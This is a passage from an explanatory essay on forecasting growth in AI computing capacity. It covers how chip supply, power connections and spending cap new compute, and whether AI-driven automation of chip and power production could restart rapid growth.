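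Early data therefore can't show where the ceiling is. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate of annual growth ranged from 2.7 to 4.1 times, far too wide to reveal a drop from 2.5 to 2.28. A ceiling ten times higher would produce almost the same early data but delay the slowdown by ln 10 / ln 2.5 = 2.5 years. An earlier version of Europe 2031's forecast used a logistic curve to extend a projection from 2030 to 2031. This introduces little error over one year, but a curve fitted to present data would predict 2040 poorly.

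Computing also has several ceilings, most of which rise over time. The compute that companies can install in a year is the smallest of three amounts:

new compute = min(what buyers can pay for, what factories can make, what data centres can power)

When the supply of one input falls behind, growth in computing drops to that input's pace, so the slowdown comes in steps. Growth in new compute could slow from 2.5-fold a year to about 1.6-fold once AI chips use all the advanced wafers, then to 1.5-fold if the power supply for AI grew only 10% a year. Growth can also recover when suppliers remove a bottleneck, as TSMC did in chip packaging after 2024.

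Under the same formula, a policy's effect depends on whether chips or power connections are scarcer. Suppose factories make chips that need 40 GW in one year and utilities can connect 50 GW. If new permit rules delay 5 GW of connections, companies still install 40 GW. If a trade restriction reduces chip output by 5 GW, they install 35 GW. The next year, factories make chips for 60 GW and utilities can connect 55 GW. The same permit rules would then reduce installations by 5 GW, and the trade restriction would have no effect.

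### Could AI restart fast growth?

These forecasts mostly assume that people will keep building factories and power stations at about the present pace. But if AI systems and robots did most of the work of designing chips, building fabs and making the machines inside them, each increase in computing would also add labour for producing more. Limits that now rise 10–30% a year could then rise much faster. Epoch AI notes that in standard economic models, the economy could grow ten times as fast or more if AI replaced most human labour. *AI in 2030* also lists extensive automation of research as a possible break in the trend.

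Edelman and Ho accept that robots could speed up construction and that AI could improve project designs, but they don't expect this to prevent a slowdown. Even Dean, whose scenario has AI automating AI research in 2027, raised his forecast of that year's average chip efficiency only from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. He expected companies to use most of the automated research for other things.

Faster progress in software would be weak evidence for a restart, because it doesn't produce more wafers or turbines. Shorter waits for physical equipment would be much stronger evidence, for example if ASML doubled its output of EUV machines in a year instead of raising it by 30%, or if manufacturers delivered large gas turbines within one year instead of four. Another sign would be price-performance improving by well over 40% a year for several years without help from falling profit margins or cheaper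 memory. None of this had happened by late 2026.
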